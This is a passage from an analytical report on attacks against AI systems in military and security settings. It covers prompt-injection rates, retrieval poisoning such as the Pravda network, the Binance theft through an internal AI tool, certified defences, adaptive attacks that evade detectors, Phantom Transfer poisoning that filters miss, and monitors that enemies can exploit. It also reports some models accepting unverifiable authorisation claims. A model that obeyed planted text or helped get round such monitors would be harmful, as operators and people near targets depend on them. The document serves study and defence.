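So some targets give way quickly and others hold out against a hundred tries, much like the prompts in the command-backdoor experiment.

The two results for Opus 4.6 come from different jobs, and a success rate for the model means little unless the job is also reported. An agent that writes code in a constrained setting probably meets fewer kinds of text than one that has to look at whatever is on a screen and decide where to click. The screen test may also have used as few as 14 scenarios. Its rates after 200 attempts equal 11 and 8 out of 14.

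The models became harder to attack during 2026. On one benchmark with 15 attempts, the attack success rate fell from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Opus 5. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios in which Opus 5 operated a web browser. That result is strong, but it doesn't rule out a small weakness. If 2.3 percent of such scenarios were vulnerable, a test of 129 would still find none about one time in twenty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on the external benchmark. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test.

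At a rate of 2.0 percent, an enemy who wants one headquarters to misread one report is unlikely to succeed. The enemy also usually can't see how the system responded, so they don't know which wording to improve. But a force still using a model it approved in 2025 would face rates closer to those in the first three rows of the table, and the newest Claude results don't carry over to other developers' models.

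### When the planted text gives no orders

An attacker can get a false statement into a model's answer without giving the model any instructions. A system that uses retrieval looks up documents and repeats what they contain. If someone has planted a false document, the model can follow its owner's instructions exactly and still return the attacker's claim. Resistance to prompt injection does not prevent this, because the planted document contains no instructions.

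A typical retrieval system converts the question and every stored document into lists of numbers, compares them, and hands the closest few documents to the model:

```
closeness(d)  =  similarity( numbers for the question, numbers for document d )
answer        =  f_w( question + the k closest documents )
```

The attacker has to get planted documents among the k closest and make them convincing enough for the model to repeat. In the 2024 experiment *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues planted five texts for each question in collections of millions of documents, and got the answer they wanted about 90 percent of the time. The size of the collection gave little protection because the model received only the k closest documents, and when k is five, all of them can be planted.

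Competition from genuine documents matters much more. Suppose P planted documents and G genuine ones are equally close to the question. On average, the model receives

```
planted documents among the k closest  =  k × P / (P + G)

k = 5, P = 20, G = 400:    5 × 20/420  ≈  0.2
k = 5, P = 20, G = 2:      5 × 20/22   ≈  4.5
```

The same 20 documents would have little effect on an answer about a famous battle but would dominate an answer about a village that only two reporters have covered. Attackers can do better than these averages by wording their text like the question they expect.

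Unlike poisoned training data, a planted source takes effect as soon as the system indexes it and stops working when someone removes it. It also gives the attacker much less control than a hidden instruction that the system follows. The attacker chooses a claim, but not who will ask about it or what they will do with the answer.

### The Pravda network

The best-known possible case is the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites that republish Russian state media and similar sources in many languages. Hershkovitz describes how the network has placed manipulated content in open sources, including several language editions of Wikipedia. Developers may later collect this content as training data, and retrieval systems may fetch it. Users can then encounter the network's claims in a chatbot's answer without visiting any of its sites.

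Some researchers think this is the network's purpose. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, called the practice "LLM grooming" in early 2025. It argued that the sites were probably meant for the software that collects web text, because they had so much material, so few human visitors and such poor design. In March 2025, the news-rating company NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time, and some cited the network's articles as sources.

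Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reached a different conclusion later that year in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, finding little evidence that anyone had successfully groomed the four chatbots they audited. Five percent of the chatbots' answers repeated disinformation, and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, in most cases with a warning that the source was disputed or unverified. The researchers attributed these references mainly to data voids, meaning subjects on which reliable sources are scarce.

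Part of the gap comes from the questions. NewsGuard chose claims it already knew the network had spread, and asked about each in three ways: neutrally, with a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as someone who wanted help spreading it. A chatbot that writes propaganda on request has a fault, but the network did not necessarily cause it. NewsGuard's figure is therefore better read as the rate at which chatbots fail under pressure than as the rate an ordinary user would see.

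The two explanations overlap. In the formula above, a data void is a low value of G, and the network supplies a high value of P. Alyukov and colleagues better explain why the claims surface where they do, but an operation that publishes on everything will be the first to fill any void that opens. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by asking the same questions with the network's sites blocked from retrieval. If another unreliable site took their place, the void would be the main cause. Both audits tested chatbots from 2025, so their percentages may not describe current ones.

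An intelligence service should find the data-void explanation at least as worrying as the other one, because its analysts rarely need a language model for well-covered events. They ask about a bridge, a warehouse or a minor commander, on which there may be two genuine reports or none.

### Who can write to a decision-support system

Military decision-support systems draw on several kinds of text, and an enemy can plant false information in some more easily than others. Anyone can write to open sources, such as social media and local news. Intercepted messages take more effort, because the enemy has to transmit something and hope that the right people are listening. In 1944 the Allies broadcast radio traffic for an army group that didn't exist, to mislead the Germans about where the invasion of France would come. Reports from the force's own soldiers are the hardest to falsify, because the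 enemy needs an intruder, a double agent or an honest soldier who has believed a false story.

Adversaries could deliver injected instructions by the same routes. If software transcribes an intercepted call and a language model summarises the transcript, a speaker on the call could say an instruction meant for the model. A human listener would find that very odd, so the trick works only where nobody listens to the recording.

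There appears to be no public case of an enemy using either method against a military decision-support system. Rosen and Anderson-Samways base their warnings about these systems on failures seen in experiments with frontier models, and they think such failures could plausibly affect military operations.

### From a planted post to a target list

Suppose Red wants Blue to bomb a grain store, so that Blue wastes its missiles and is blamed when the town goes hungry. Over two nights, one Red officer uses six accounts to post that military trucks are driving into the store. The posts contain no instructions or hidden text.

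| Stage | What happens | Where a person could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Blue's software gathers the six posts | Check the accounts, which all opened in the same month |
| Summary | A model writes that several residents saw military trucks at the store | Open the posts behind that sentence and compare them |
| Combination | Another model adds a satellite image of trucks at the store and calculates a confidence level | Ask whether the posts share an origin, and whether grain lorries would look the same |
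| Recommendation | The store appears on a ranked list of targets | Send a drone to look for something that Red can't easily stage |
| Approval | An officer asks for strike options and a commander authorises one | Ask what else the building is used for, and who lives nearby |

The damage happens mostly in the summary, where one author turns into "several residents". Suppose that, before the posts, one such building in 50 was a military depot, and that an honest resident is three times as likely to report military trucks at a real depot as at an ordinary store. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by three:

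```
before any posts:           odds  1 : 49                   =   2%
six independent residents:  odds  3^6 : 49  =  729 : 49    ≈  94%
one honest resident:        odds  3 : 49                   ≈   6%
one enemy officer:          odds  1 : 49                   =   2%
```

The 94 percent figure would be correct if the reports were independent, but they are not. A later model, or an officer who sees only the list, can't tell this because the summary no longer contains the account names. The satellite image shows trucks, which are expected at a grain store, so it should barely change the odds. But it will look like confirmation to someone who has just read that the trucks are military.

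Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that operators trust these systems too readily, particularly when time is short and software has merged several steps of analysis into one recommendation. Operators are also more likely to accept what fits their expectations, so Red's deception is more likely to work in a place where Blue already suspects a depot. They recommend that a person carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle, and that the system keep readable records of its reasoning. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons doesn't cover decision-support systems, and they blame this gap on a mistaken presumption that such systems leave human judgement intact.

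A quick web search may not help, because an analyst who looks up the grain store will probably find the same six posts, and perhaps a local news site that repeated them. Hershkovitz calls this a shared distortion, in which people and machines reason from the same corrupted material. He recommends exercises that test how analysts behave when an AI system's output is plausible but unreliable.

Red could instead try prompt injection by putting an instruction to the summarising model in one of the posts. If the model followed it, it might drop a genuine resident's photograph of grain sacks, which no number of false posts could make it do. But prompt injection has a low success rate against recent models, and the instruction would expose Red to anyone who read the post. Ordinary false posts can achieve less but are more reliable, and six posts about trucks look innocent even after somebody becomes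 suspicious.

Even if everything works, Red's control is still limited. Red has chosen the error and the place, but it can't make Blue's software collect the posts, see whether the store has reached the list, or set the hour of a strike. The same lie might have fooled human analysts, as fake radio traffic did in 1944. Learned systems add speed, and they let a claim travel far from its source before anyone has to vouch for it.

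### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the largest recent theft in which a victim's own AI tool played a part. The tool was one step in a long and mostly conventional break-in. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports that the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group, and that North Korea denied it.

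Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, sets out the steps from Binance's own account:

- In June, an engineer on the team that ran Binance's wallets clicked on a malicious search advertisement and installed a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the attackers had already learned who did what on the team.
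- In September, a false recruiter approached a second engineer, who was looking for a job. After several interviews, the engineer downloaded a coding test onto his work computer. It contained malware that the computer's security software didn't detect.
- On October 20, the attackers used that computer to get into an internal AI tool, and through it took over the computers of the first engineer and of a third.
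- On October 29, they logged in to the third engineer's computer, used the first engineer's stolen credentials to install a program on Binance's systems, and ran a malicious script. Within four minutes, five wallets had sent them 233 million units of the currency XRP, and other currencies followed.

According to Constantin, about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted by November 3. Binance has since rebuilt the AI tool and its access controls.

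Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the victim's AI was the only new element in the Binance hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he describes the other steps, from the false recruiter to the reused credentials, as classic methods and says "none of it required a model". He argues that people have asked since 2023 what hackers could do with AI, but much less often what they could do with the AI their victims have installed. He calls this the first large incident in which that question appears in the public record. Segal has a commercial interest in the subject because his company makes software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, but the published timeline supports his account of the other steps.

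The timeline is less clear about the step he considers new. Binance's account doesn't describe hidden instructions or any text that misled a model. The attackers may have posed as the engineer and asked the tool to do something, or they may have used its connections to other computers without involving a model. In the second case, any program with similar connections would have worked equally well, and the theft would be an ordinary intrusion through an AI product. The theft is good evidence that an internal tool's access is worth stealing, but not of prompt injection.

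If the attackers did give the tool orders, a model that ignored every hidden instruction would still have been vulnerable, because orders from an engineer's own computer look like the user's. Models have to judge such orders differently, and not all of them have improved at it. According to the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic tested the model without its production safeguards and found that it refused malicious requests in coding and computer-use settings less often than the other models compared. An intruder using an employee's computer also needs the model to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify, and the Mythos 5.1 system card reports that Mythos 5.1 did so somewhat more readily than Opus 5.

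## What defences can and cannot guarantee

After the theft, Binance rebuilt the access controls around its AI tool. That limits what the next intruder can do through the tool, even if the model inside it is as easy to fool as before. Other defences try to make the model itself harder to fool, and they promise different things:

| Kind of defence | What the owner can claim | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
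| Proof | No attack within a stated limit changes the answer | An attack outside the limit |
| Measured reduction | Known attacks succeed less often than before | An attack nobody tested |
| Damage limit | Certain harms can't follow, whatever the model outputs | A harm the system has to be able to cause to do its job |

### Randomised smoothing

Adding random noise to an input many times and combining the answers can disable some backdoors. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much protection it gives against crafted inputs. The system makes many copies of an image, adds fresh noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If p_A is the share of copies that get this answer, p_B the share that get the runner-up, and σ the standard deviation of the noise, then no change to the image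 smaller than R can alter the result:

```
R  =  (σ / 2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )
```

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 90 percent becomes 1.28. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, each scaled from 0 to 1. If σ is 0.5 and the model labels 90 percent of the noisy copies "tank" and 10 percent "bus", R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. If the shares are 99 percent and 1 percent, R is 1.16.

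The proof works because altering the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the cloud is wide compared with the shift, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote can't change much. R is the distance at which the worst possible model would switch to another answer.

Noise also makes images harder to classify. These are the results from 2019 on ImageNet:

| Radius R | Images classified correctly, with proof | Ordinary accuracy |
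|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Later methods can certify more images, but a radius of this size still allows very little change. A typical network receives an ImageNet photograph as 150,528 numbers. Spread evenly over all of them, a change of size 0.5 moves each by a third of one brightness step, which an ordinary image file can't even record. A painted roof patch is far larger. If it is 36 pixels square in the drone's image and changes each colour value by half its range, its size is

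```
0.5 × √(36 × 36 × 3)  ≈  31
```

That is ten times the largest radius in the table, so the proof doesn't apply to the patch. The smoothed model might still recognise the tank, but nobody can guarantee that it will.

The system also has to estimate p_A and p_B from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9 percent. About 40 copies are enough for a radius of σ if the model gives the same answer for all of them. A radius of 4σ takes about 100,000 copies, according to *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023). For a camera that records 30 frames a second, the system would have to run the model three million times a second.

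### Partition-and-vote training

Smoothing the input doesn't stop an attacker who plants training data. Levine and Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) proved a guarantee against such poisoning by limiting how many models each sample can affect. The owner splits the training set into parts, trains a separate submodel on each, and lets the submodels vote. A fixed formula assigns each sample to a part based only on the sample's content, such as the sum of an image's pixel values. Adding a sample therefore doesn't move the others and can corrupt only the submodel trained on it. The proof assumes the worst case, in which one planted sample gives the attacker full control of that submodel's vote.

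Suppose an owner trains 250 submodels, and 140 of them label an image "tank", 90 "bus" and 20 "truck". "Tank" leads by 50 votes. Each planted sample can turn at most one vote for "tank" into one for "bus", which cuts the lead by two:

```
after 24 planted samples:   tank 116, bus 114    still "tank"
after 25 planted samples:   tank 115, bus 115    a tie

guaranteed against m planted samples if   lead  ≥  2m + 1
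```

The guarantee therefore covers 24 planted samples but only 12 altered ones, because altering a sample removes the original from one part and may add the new version to another. Even a unanimous vote of 250 submodels would protect an answer against only about 125 planted samples.

More submodels raise that ceiling, but each one then has less data to learn from. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each of 250 submodels gets about 200 and classifies only 35 percent of test images correctly. Voting raises this to 56 percent. The last column below shows how much tampering the system provably withstands on at least half of the test images:

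| What the attacker can change | Submodels | Ordinary accuracy | Tampering withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and labels | 50 | 70% | 9 images added or removed |
| Images and labels | 250 | 56% | 5 images added or removed |
| Images and labels | 1,000 | 45% | None |
| Labels only | 50 | 91% | 25 labels changed |
| Labels only | 250 | 90% | 124 labels changed |
| Labels only | 1,000 | 89% | 392 labels changed |

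A hostile annotator who adds 250 images in a week could affect all 250 submodels, which is well beyond what the guarantee covers. The method does much better when only the labels are in doubt, because every submodel can then learn general features from all the images. That would suit an army that films its own exercises and pays a contractor to label the footage.

Later work has improved the method slightly. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) raised the share of CIFAR-10 images with a guarantee by up to 3.87 percentage points without lowering ordinary accuracy. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) found that 16 narrow submodels took 2.9 hours to train, compared with 5.3 for one wide model, but six to eight times as long to run.

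Language models are harder to protect this way because changing one word affects everything the model writes afterwards, and most changes are harmless. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, therefore calculate how much poison an attacker would need to produce one particular harmful output. In the vote above, an attacker who wants "truck" has to overtake both other answers, which takes at least 64 planted samples:

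```
take 57 votes from "tank" and 7 from "bus":   truck 84, tank 83, bus 83
```

Ghitu and Wicker could certify an agent's choice of tools against an attacker who alters up to 0.5 percent of the training data. In tests with real backdoor attacks, having many submodels vote cut the attack success rate from between 40 and 48 percent to below 6 percent. But running many submodels is slow, and the work deals with poisoning in later training. If the submodels all start from one downloaded model that already has a backdoor, they may all inherit it.

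The proof's guarantee is also stated as a number of samples, which is the wrong measure for an enemy that stages its own behaviour. If every picture of a missile launcher shows it in a convoy, all 250 submodels will learn the same false clue. Wang and Feizi describe a variant that trains each submodel on a different period. This would help against an enemy that painted stripes on its trucks for four weeks, but not against one that used the same convoys in exercises for five years.

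### Adversarial training and patch removal

Adversarial training gives no proof, but it can handle larger changes. The owner attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the correct answer for each crafted input:

```
choose w to minimise   (1/n) × Σ [ highest loss( f_w(x_i + δ), y_i ) over all permitted δ ]
```

The computer can't find the highest loss exactly, so it runs an attack of several small steps and trains the model on the result. With a ten-step attack, each round of training takes about eleven times as much computation. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) says the total computation can easily be 100 to more than 1,000 times that of normal training.

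Goodfellow and colleagues reported in 2014 that adversarial training cut a network's error rate on digits altered to fool it from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. That improvement and later ones on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard are large, but they apply to the type and size of change the owner chose to train on.

Another approach is to find patches and remove them before the detector runs. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 patch defences, most of which work this way, on pictures of people. Patches reduced the detectors' average precision to 30.74 out of 100, and the best defence raised it to 76.53. Another defence was almost as good but took about 30 seconds per image, far too slow for a drone. Two of the 11 come with proofs, but these cover only patches up to a certain size and number, and an enemy can exceed those limits.

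### Filtering out poisoned data

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe poisoned data that filters couldn't reliably remove. They instructed one language model to love a particular subject, such as the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to ordinary requests. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the subject or showed any detectable liking for it. The remaining answers looked harmless, such as "59°" for a temperature conversion. But other models fine-tuned on these answers often named the subject when asked for their favourite.

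None of 11 defences applied to the data consistently stopped this. In one, a separate language model checked the answers after being told exactly how the attack worked and what it targeted. In another, a model rewrote every answer. A classifier trained to recognise the poison was right only about 30 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

The attack became less effective as the poisoned share of the data fell, and the datasets in the experiments were normally 100 percent poisoned. An owner who mixes data from many sources is therefore at much less risk than one who buys a whole fine-tuning set from a single contractor. The attack's success rate also varied widely. When the subject was Ronald Reagan, it succeeded 96 percent of the time on one model and 6 percent on another. Tests of the finished model sometimes revealed the attack, though less reliably when a password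 triggered the behaviour.

Repairing a poisoned model isn't dependable either. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) finds that retraining a suspect model on trusted data works against some attacks but not all.

### What GARD produced

In 2019 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, or GARD. Existing defences worked only against particular attacks, and according to DARPA's *GARD*, the programme sought defences that would work against broad categories of attack. The programme also helped to fund Levine and Feizi's work on partition-and-vote training.

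GARD's main public products are tools for testing. They include Armory, a platform for repeatable evaluations; the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences that IBM started; and APRICOT, a set of photographs of printed patches in real scenes. Bruce Draper, who managed the programme, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* that the aim was to help developers build defended systems, and that it was hard to know whether commercial AI was safe.

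By March 2024 DARPA's GARD programme was winding down, and some of the programme's tools had passed to the Pentagon's AI office. The DARPA official Matt Turek says in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) that GARD built "state-of-the-art defenses" against noise patterns and physical attacks, but he gives no success rates. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard shows that a state-of-the-art defence can still fail often. Better testing tools may prove more useful than any single defence from GARD. A later DARPA programme, SABER, focuses on attacking military AI to find its weaknesses.

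### Attackers who know about the defence

Researchers often test a new defence against attacks that other people designed before the defence existed. A real attacker can design a new one with the defence in mind. Suppose an owner adds a detector that gives each image a suspicion score. The attacker only has to include that score in the calculation:

```
fixed attack:      choose δ to minimise   loss( f_w(x + δ), t )
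adaptive attack:   choose δ to minimise   loss( f_w(x + δ), t )  +  λ × suspicion(x + δ)
```

Here t is the label the attacker wants, and λ sets how much weight the search gives to avoiding the detector. The search may find a blind spot that the model and the detector share, which a test on fixed attacks can't do because nobody designed those attacks to look for one.

Cohen and colleagues noted in 2019 that stronger attacks had already broken most defences without proofs. The same has since happened with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used search algorithms, reinforcement learning and human testers against 12 defences meant to stop prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules). The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of them were near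 zero. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that another team defeated all eight prompt-injection defences it tested.

That benchmark applies the same idea to agents that browse the web. The attacker controls a pop-up and the page behind it, and hides the real aim behind innocent-looking instructions. A non-adaptive attacker uses one fixed design, while an adaptive attacker gets up to ten rounds against the defended agent and can revise the pages after seeing each response. Zheng and colleagues also found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass the patch defences, though defences with complex or random components held up relatively well.

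A wartime enemy usually can't get this kind of feedback, so a defence that fails in an adaptive test may still stop most real attacks. But the owner can't know how much the enemy has learned from captured drones, so the success rate of fixed attacks in testing is only a lower bound on what a well-informed enemy could achieve. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, found that defences trained on known attacks "are not effective for novel attacks".

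### Limits on what a compromised model can do

Engineers can usually patch a flaw in ordinary software. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report on an expert workshop, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) explain that fixing a machine-learning model may require expensive retraining or make the model worse at its normal job, and that it may be impossible. They expect some owners to keep using models despite known weaknesses. Those owners need to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

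Defence against poisoned data starts with provenance, a record of where each sample came from and who has changed it. Raff and colleagues suggest signing each image together with its label, which would expose any later change to either. The records also help with recovery. If an army finds out that a labeller has been working for the enemy, it can remove everything that person labelled and retrain the model. But signatures can't reveal that a label was already wrong when the labeller signed it, and they don't help with a downloaded model whose training data nobody recorded.

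Narrow permissions reduce what an attacker gains from a successful prompt injection. An assistant that reads strangers' emails and private files but can't send anything out can't leak the files, even if an attacker instructs it to. Ordinary code enforces the restriction, so it holds even when the model doesn't recognise an attack. The National Academies recommend applying "zero trust" to all of the Air Force's AI systems, which means checking every user, device and program each time it asks for access and giving it only the access it needs. They also point out that zero trust conflicts with retraining on footage from operations, because the enemy has influenced that footage.

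Independent sensors can catch an error that affects only one of them, as RAND's researchers expected, but not an error that affects them all. A fallback mode takes control away from the model when something looks wrong. In the version the National Academies describe, a separate monitor compares the system's outputs with fixed limits and takes over if they fall outside those limits. Engineers can test the monitor by planting their own backdoor, triggering it and checking whether the monitor responds.

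Such a monitor could stop a drone from leaving its permitted area. The monitor wouldn't detect a tank mislabelled as a bus, since "bus" is a normal output. The enemy can also exploit the fallback. If a drone flies home whenever its camera and radar disagree, a patch that fools only the camera is enough to send it home.

### Whether human review is enough

Requiring a person to approve every strike, a common answer to these problems, works only if that person can tell when the machine is wrong. People are often bad at this when they have a machine's advice in front of them.

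*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated breast scans using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong, compared with 82 and 46 percent for very experienced radiologists. People might do better at telling a tank from a bus, because the radiologists were rating on a scale, where it is easy to be off by one step. But the radiologists could see the original scans, while an officer who reads a summary of intelligence reports may see none of the evidence behind it.

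An enemy could copy the design of this experiment by leaving a system alone until its users trusted it. Users can also stop paying attention when no one is deceiving them. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe had an operator on board to take over in an emergency, but US investigators found that the operator had been looking at her phone.

Time pressure makes proper review harder. At the rate reported for the American campaign against Iran, about 340 targets a day, a single reviewer working around the clock would have about four minutes for each. Adding reviewers would allow more time per target, but reviewers who all read the same summary will tend to make the same mistake. The National Academies also conclude that the effect of attacks on people and AI working together "has not been well understood", so nobody has a reliable figure for how many attacks human review would stop.

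Human review is most useful when the reviewer has information that the attacker couldn't influence. A reviewer who looks at the photograph can see that a striped truck is a truck. For the grain store, a reviewer would need fresh evidence and enough time to get it. Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's would probably help too, but it would sacrifice much of the speed that armies buy these systems for.

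### Robust models or sound system design

Raff and colleagues argue that most organisations should put their effort into the system around the model instead of making the model robust. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. Let c_n be the cost of an ordinary error and c_a the cost of a successful attack. Their comparison assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust one makes no more errors under attack than usual. The robust model then breaks even when

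```
(1 − p) × z × c_n   =   p × (A − z) × c_a

equal costs:   z = p × A
```

If an ordinary model is 95 percent accurate, 1 percent of inputs are attacks and all errors are equally harmful, a robust model must be at least 94.05 percent accurate to be worth using. That allows a loss of 0.95 points, but Bunzel found that robust models lost an average of 8.5 points of accuracy on ImageNet. At that loss, a robust model would be worth using only if about 9 percent of inputs were attacks, even before counting the extra cost of training.

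Owners can also use cheaper measures to make attacks rarer or less useful, such as requiring users to identify themselves, adding hand-written rules, and retraining every few months so that old attacks stop working. They can also check a random sample of the model's answers by hand. If 300 random checks find no attacks, the owner can be about 95 percent confident that attacks make up less than 1 percent of inputs.

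These arguments are persuasive for a company that handles millions of similar requests, but weaker for an army. One attack on one road may matter more than thousands of ordinary errors, and random checks could easily miss it. In the formula, with attacks on 1 percent of inputs and a loss of 8.5 points, the robust model is the better choice once a successful attack does about ten times as much harm as an ordinary error. Losing a battle because a detector missed a column of tanks would surely do more harm than that. But even the best robust models fail on many attacks, so the formula overstates their benefit.

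Some of the paper's judgements are also out of date. In 2023, Raff and colleagues rated poisoning by outsiders as unrealistic, but Souly, Hu and their colleagues have since shown how little poisoned text can plant a backdoor in a language model. Raff and colleagues also accept that robust models are worth having when a motivated attacker can take a deployed product apart and study it, as hackers did with an antivirus program. That exception covers many weapons, since an enemy can do the same with a crashed drone.

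System design also can't remove a danger that comes from an ability the system needs. An AI office assistant can do its work without permission to delete files, but an attack drone must be able to strike something. If it loses its radio link in the last seconds of flight, no person can review its choice, and its software may attack any target inside the permitted area. Its owner can make that area smaller or require a live link, but either restriction makes the drone less useful against an enemy that jams radio.

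## Whether an armed force would choose these attacks

A force that wants to stop an enemy drone can shoot it down, jam its radio, put out decoys or bomb the building its operators work in. An attack on the drone's learned software is worth the trouble only if it sometimes does better, so the argument that such attacks are a serious military danger needs five premises:

- The attacker can reach the system's training data or its inputs.
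- The attacker knows enough about the model.
- The effect survives field conditions.
- The attack achieves more for its cost than jamming, decoys, hacking or bombing.
- It still works when the attacker needs it.

Any one planned attack needs all five to hold. If each had an 80 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the attack would work about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 33%). The owner's overall risk can be higher, because the enemy can choose among many attacks and needs only one for which all five hold.

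### China's counter-AI doctrine

The clearest sign that an armed force takes these attacks seriously comes from China. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) trains for "counter-AI warfare", according to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*. PLA Daily, the army's newspaper, divides the subject into attacks on data, algorithms and computing power, and argues that the most reliable approach is to hit all three at once. Many of the methods would work just as well on software that has learned nothing:

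| Target | Methods in Chinese writing | Would they work on hand-written rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Coatings and emitters that imitate another vehicle's radar, heat and even engine vibration; corrupted samples | The imitation would, but the corrupted samples need a system that trains on them |
| Algorithms | Crafted inputs, and tricks that send the software on fruitless searches | Some of the tricks might |
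| Computing power | Strikes on data centres and links; floods of electromagnetic noise | Yes |

A 2024 study by PLA researchers also lists backdoors and data pollution, but listing techniques doesn't show that anyone can carry them out.

The best example of the doctrine in practice is an exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. Blue fired on Red's artillery in the dark and seemed to destroy it. When Blue started moving its guns to avoid return fire, the umpires stopped the exercise and said that Red had already destroyed more than half of Blue's fire units. Red's commander said he had filled the range with decoy guns and fake unit and troop signatures. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting had selected the decoys as targets, and firing on them had revealed Blue's positions.

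Red's decoys produced a chosen error, since Blue fired where Red wanted it to. But nothing in the account suggests that Red knew anything about Blue's model, computed a pattern to fool it or tampered with its data. A human gunner who saw the same signals might well have fired too.

Chinese companies' products support the same conclusion. Defense One lists camouflage that hides radar, infrared and visual signatures, inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts, and equipment that generates false targets. Most of the AI software on the list is sold as defence. But the list is only weak evidence about the PLA's priorities, because nobody would advertise a backdoor meant for secret use.

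### Reaching the data and knowing the model

Hershkovitz makes the best case that an enemy can reach the data. Defence and intelligence agencies often fine-tune public models, so one poisoned model or dataset may end up in systems that many agencies use.

Data that has been collected may never be used for training. SABER, DARPA's programme for attacking military AI, will test poisoned data. When a bidder asked whether the defending team was certain to train on it, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) replied that there were "no guarantees necessarily". If engineers discard most of their footage, an enemy could stage an elaborate scene for the camera without affecting the next model.

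Hershkovitz also warns that a poisoned satellite classifier could mislead strategic assessments for months, because neither human observers nor redundant sensors can check it. The warning seems too strong for pictures of the ground, which analysts can examine directly and compare with images from other satellites. It is more plausible for software that tracks objects in orbit.

How much an attacker needs to know about a model is harder to settle. RAND's small classifier did almost as badly against an attacker who knew nothing about it as against one who knew everything. But DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) points out that most demonstrations have taken place in laboratories, where the researchers controlled all the data and could look inside the model. SABER plans to give its attackers four levels of access, from white-box to what it calls "hidden-box".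 If the results were published, they could show how much keeping a model secret protects a real vehicle.

### Field conditions and the SABER programme

Hershkovitz writes that camouflage patterns and adversarial patches "have been shown to reliably deceive classifiers". But DARPA's *SABER* says such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", and that researchers have usually tested them under much more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield. RAND's printed patches, which stopped working once the drone climbed above about 100 feet, fit DARPA's description better.

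Still, the lack of a demonstration doesn't show that an attack would fail. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who runs the programme, lists what the Pentagon lacked for a proper trial, including a testing ground, adequate tools and procedures for the attackers. He also notes that nobody had combined physical objects, computed attacks, hacking and electronic warfare in one operation, as a capable enemy presumably would.

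SABER is meant to fill this gap with two exercises of nine months each. In the first, an autonomous ground vehicle has to cross rough terrain while the attackers interfere with its perception. In the second, a drone flies reconnaissance or strike missions. The attackers can first use electronic warfare to cut off the human operator, then feed false data to the software that takes over. They have to deal with several sensors, so the exercises should also test RAND's expectation that combining sensors defeats most attacks.

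Bastian gives the formula for scoring the attackers. For the ground vehicle it comes to

```
P  =  average speed under attack / average speed without attack
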